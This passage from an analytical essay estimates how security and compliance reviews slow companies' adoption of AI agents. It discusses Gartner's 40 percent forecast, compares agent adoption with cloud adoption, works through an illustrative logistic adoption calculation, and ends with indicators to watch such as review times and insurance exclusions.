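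None of these dates forecasts when ordinary companies will deploy agents. The main milestone is an "automated coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI company could reach that point before any bank lets an agent release a payment. According to the August update, the forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. A forecaster would have to add time for integration and review to get a date for the invoice agent.

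Revenue tracks deployment somewhat more closely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Customers were therefore buying about as fast as the scenario assumed, although this revenue includes chatbot subscriptions.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. But *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the two sides published in Asterisk in November 2025, predicts that AI will spread fairly gradually until it can do virtually everything that top human experts can. Until then, industries will hand over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the workflows it needs. The essay also says that AI might still be unusable in "high-assurance settings" in 2029. That may prove too pessimistic,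 because the essay predates the much more capable models of 2026. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI's abilities will jump, and neither side's case depends on how long institutions such as banks take to approve vendors.

### Gartner's 40 percent

Gartner (2025) forecast that 40 percent of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in August 2025. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that requires a growth rate *r* of at least 1.9 a year, about three times the rate calculated from McKinsey's surveys of large organizations.

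The forecast growth can be so fast because Gartner counts products. Suppose the manufacturer uses 20 business applications and eight gain an agent in a software update. By Gartner's measure, 40 percent of its applications include agents, even if the security team has switched off all eight. The measure also depends on what software companies call an agent. Gartner itself warns of "agentwashing", calling an assistant an agent when it can't operate independently.

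The forecast's wording is also ambiguous. The release first says 40 percent but later says "up to 40%", which a result of 15 percent would also satisfy. Gartner updated the release in September 2025 without changing this forecast, but it did soften another. The original August version said agents "will drive" about 30 percent of revenue from enterprise applications, while the updated version presents this as a best case for 2035.

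Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that Gartner also predicts companies will cancel 40 percent of agent projects by 2027, partly because their business value is unclear. This is compatible with the forecast about applications. A company that cancels four of its ten projects still has six, and its software suppliers may add agents to their products whatever it decides.

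Companies' own expectations come closer to measuring use. In Deloitte's survey, 74 percent of respondents expected at least moderate use of agents by 2027. Of those, 23 percent expected extensive use and 5 percent expected agents to become a core part of the business, or about 17 and 4 percent of all respondents. Most of these leaders therefore predicted wide adoption without very deep use, much like the early adoption of the cloud.

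### How good a guide is the cloud?

Large European firms adopted the cloud fastest even though they worried most about its security. Accounting records moved there years later. Some of the ways agents differ from cloud services should make security and compliance reviews less of an obstacle.

A company can receive an agent as part of software it has already approved. If an update adds an invoice agent to a manufacturer's accounting software, the vendor has already passed a security review, a contract is in place, and the invoices are in the system, so reviewers only have to examine the new feature. Many firms started using the cloud in a similar way, when they renewed their word-processing software. But the vendor's SOC 2 report may not cover the agent, and the old contract probably doesn't settle who pays if the agent sends money to a fraudster. A careful security team would keep the agent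 switched off until it had resolved these questions, though a less careful team might not notice that the update had added an agent.

AI can also do some of the compliance work. In the IIA's example of a vendor review, AI agents already do most of the preparation. The overloaded team described earlier has a backlog of 60 requests and receives 15 more each month. If AI lets it clear 30 a month instead of 10, the backlog disappears in four months. But AI also makes agents cheaper to build. If that raises requests to 30 a month, the backlog stays at 60 and each new request waits two months.

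However, faster paperwork doesn't shorten an audit's observation period. A vendor's AI might also write the answers and a customer's AI approve them, without anyone checking whether they are true. The review would then be fast but nearly worthless, like the reports that Delve's accuser described.

Higher returns make companies less willing to wait for a review. If the invoice agent saves $10,000 a month, a three-month delay for review costs $30,000. If better models raise the savings to $50,000 a month, the same delay costs $150,000. Suppose the review lowers the chance of a $400,000 loss by 10 percentage points, which makes it worth $40,000 on average. That justifies the first delay but not the second. The finance director could then pay for more reviewers or start without approval. Both would speed up deployment, but starting without approval would give up the protection of the review.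 A more capable agent may also get access to larger payments, which would make the review more valuable.

Agents are also harder to approve than cloud services because they can do more kinds of damage. A cloud provider's failure can expose a customer's data or take the customer's systems offline. An agent can do both, and it can also pay the wrong company, promise a refund by mistake or wrongly reject a job applicant. Encryption and backups addressed many concerns about the cloud, but they don't prevent those last three mistakes.

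Agents also change more often than the systems reviewers are used to. If a vendor changes models four times a year and a bank spends two weeks reassessing its agent after each change, the agent is under review for eight weeks a year. These reviews disrupt the bank little if it can keep using the old model until each one is finished, but if it has to switch the agent off, it loses the use of it for about 15 percent of the year.

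The lack of settled audit criteria may matter less than it seems. Some early cloud customers probably made do with SAS 70 reports, and buyers of agents can also accept imperfect evidence, particularly for work that a person checks. Accepting such evidence is harder to justify for payments.

Cloud adoption is a better guide to how many companies will use agents than to what they will let agents do, because companies reviewing rented servers didn't have to decide how much money a server could spend on its own.

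### An illustrative forecast

A simple calculation can show how much these differences might matter. The percentages below are shares of all the work that companies would eventually give to agents if nobody required a review. Without reviews, this share follows the earlier logistic curve with *r* = 1.2 and *t₀* = 2 years, reaching 50 percent at year 2.

The calculation divides the work into three groups. Internal software work gets a weight of 30 percent and a one-month delay. Customer-facing work, such as answering complaints, gets 50 percent and a six-month delay. Legally binding actions in regulated firms, such as a bank's loan decision, get 20 percent, a one-year delay and a ceiling of 60 percent.

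At year 2, a delay of *d* years lowers the share from one-half to 1 / (1 + e^(1.2*d*)). A six-month delay lowers it to 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or 35 percent. For the regulated group, the share is 0.6 / (1 + e^1.2), or 14 percent.

| Kind of work | Weight | Assumed effect of review | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal software work | 30% | One-month delay | 48% | 91% |
| Customer-facing work | 50% | Six-month delay | 35% | 86% |
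| Legally binding actions in regulated firms | 20% | One-year delay, ceiling of 60% | 14% | 46% |
| All work, with reviews | 100% | – | 35% | 79% |
| All work, without reviews | 100% | – | 50% | 92% |

The total at year 2 is 0.3 × 48 + 0.5 × 35 + 0.2 × 14, or about 35 percent. Without reviews, agents would have reached that level about six months earlier.

Reviews lower the total by 15 percentage points at year 2. Customer-facing work and legally binding actions each account for about 7 of these points, although the customer-facing group is two and a half times as large. By year 4 the reduction is 12 points, 9 of which come from legally binding actions. The reduction shrinks because delays matter less as the curves flatten, but it doesn't disappear because the ceiling remains.

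The result also depends on whether reviews happen at the same time as other work. If half of the six-month delay for customer-facing work overlaps with integration that would have taken that time anyway, reviews add only three months. Customer-facing work then reaches 43 percent at year 2 instead of 35 percent, and the total rises to 38 percent.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The evidence supports the order of the three groups more strongly than it supports the numbers, since agents are already more common in software than in finance or legal work. But the calculation assumes that all three groups would follow the same adoption curve without reviews, which is almost certainly wrong. Code is easier to test, so software work would be ahead even without them.

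A six-month delay is probably too long for a typical customer-facing project. The average delay in Steffen's survey was just under three months, so the three-month version, which gives a total of 38 percent, is closer to the evidence. A one-month delay is plausible for software work, since about a third of the delayed organizations reported delays of days or weeks, but the survey did not separate software from other projects.

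The one-year delay for regulated firms is mostly a guess. Federal authorizations of cloud services took more than a year in 2024, but banks don't need such authorization to use an agent. Only 7 percent of the delayed organizations in Steffen's survey had waited more than six months. The history of hospital records suggests that legal risk may slow adoption rather than postpone its start. If adoption in the regulated group started on time but grew a third more slowly toward the same ceiling, it would reach 19 percent at year 2 and 41 percent at year 4. The total at year 2 would be only one percentage point higher than with the one-year delay.

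No study supports a 60 percent ceiling either. Removing it raises the total by 2 points at year 2 and 8 points at year 6, so it matters little for a two-year forecast. Whether such a ceiling holds depends largely on whether regulators and courts insist on human decisions even after agents become reliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope they will.

The weights are also guesses. If software's weight were closer to its share of actions in Anthropic's records, with weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the total at year 2 would be 39 percent.

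The speed *r* may be the least certain input. A value of 1.2 is close to what Deloitte's respondents expected but twice the 0.6 calculated from McKinsey's surveys of large organizations. If *r* is 0.6 and the share without reviews still reaches 50 percent at year 2, reviews lower it to 40 percent, compared with 35 percent when *r* is 1.2. The same delay lowers the share by fewer percentage points when agents spread slowly, because companies would have deployed fewer of them during the wait.

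The calculation leaves out projects that never launch. In the Cequence survey, security concerns contributed to stopping roughly 15 percent of pilots. If customer-facing work permanently lost that share, it would reach 30 percent at year 2, and the total would fall to 32 percent. A 15 percent loss is probably an upper limit, because some of those pilots would have failed for other reasons.

Across all these variations, the total at year 2 stays between 32 and 40 percent. The range is narrow only because every version assumes the total would reach 50 percent without reviews. If unreliable agents or old computer systems would have held it to 25 percent even without reviews, those problems would matter more than any of the reviews.

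### Indicators to watch

New data could replace some of these guesses within a year or two.

| Indicator | Starting point | Sign that reviews are holding agents back less |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to approval | Just under three months on average where reviews caused delays, in Steffen's survey | Shorter waits for customer-facing agents while requests keep rising |
| Share of agent actions that involve a person | 73 percent in Anthropic's records | A fall within finance or customer service |
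| Share of actions that appear irreversible | 0.8 percent in Anthropic's records | A rise without more serious incidents |
| Audit criteria | SOC 2 draft open for comment until January 15, 2027 | Large buyers accept the new reports and drop most of their own questions |

A company that approves agents in two weeks may have improved its review process, or it may be approving only agents that can't do much. Review times are therefore most useful alongside the permissions that reviewers granted and the date when the rest of the project was ready.

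Permissions can also appear to loosen when no rules have changed. If coding agents, which often work with little supervision, make up a growing share of all agents, people will be involved in a smaller share of agent actions even if every bank keeps its rules. Comparing agents within one kind of work avoids this problem.

Insurance exclusions, which are clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy, could quickly change how companies use AI agents. If the manufacturer's insurer in the earlier example excluded payments made by AI agents, the manufacturer would have to bear the $340,000 loss itself or keep a person in charge of releasing money. Many business policies renew every year, so a few large insurers could change what thousands of companies allow much sooner than a new law would. Insurers could also offer cover only if an agent has a spending limit or a particular certificate. Companies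 might then give agents more freedom, but a legally voluntary certificate would in practice be required for cover.

Knowing how often companies skip reviews would also help. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can detect whether poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks is increasing, and they consider this one of the most critical gaps in the data. Without that information, rapid deployment could mean either that reviews have become faster or that companies are skipping them. Incident reports and insurance claims may eventually help to tell the two apart, but only after some losses have happened.
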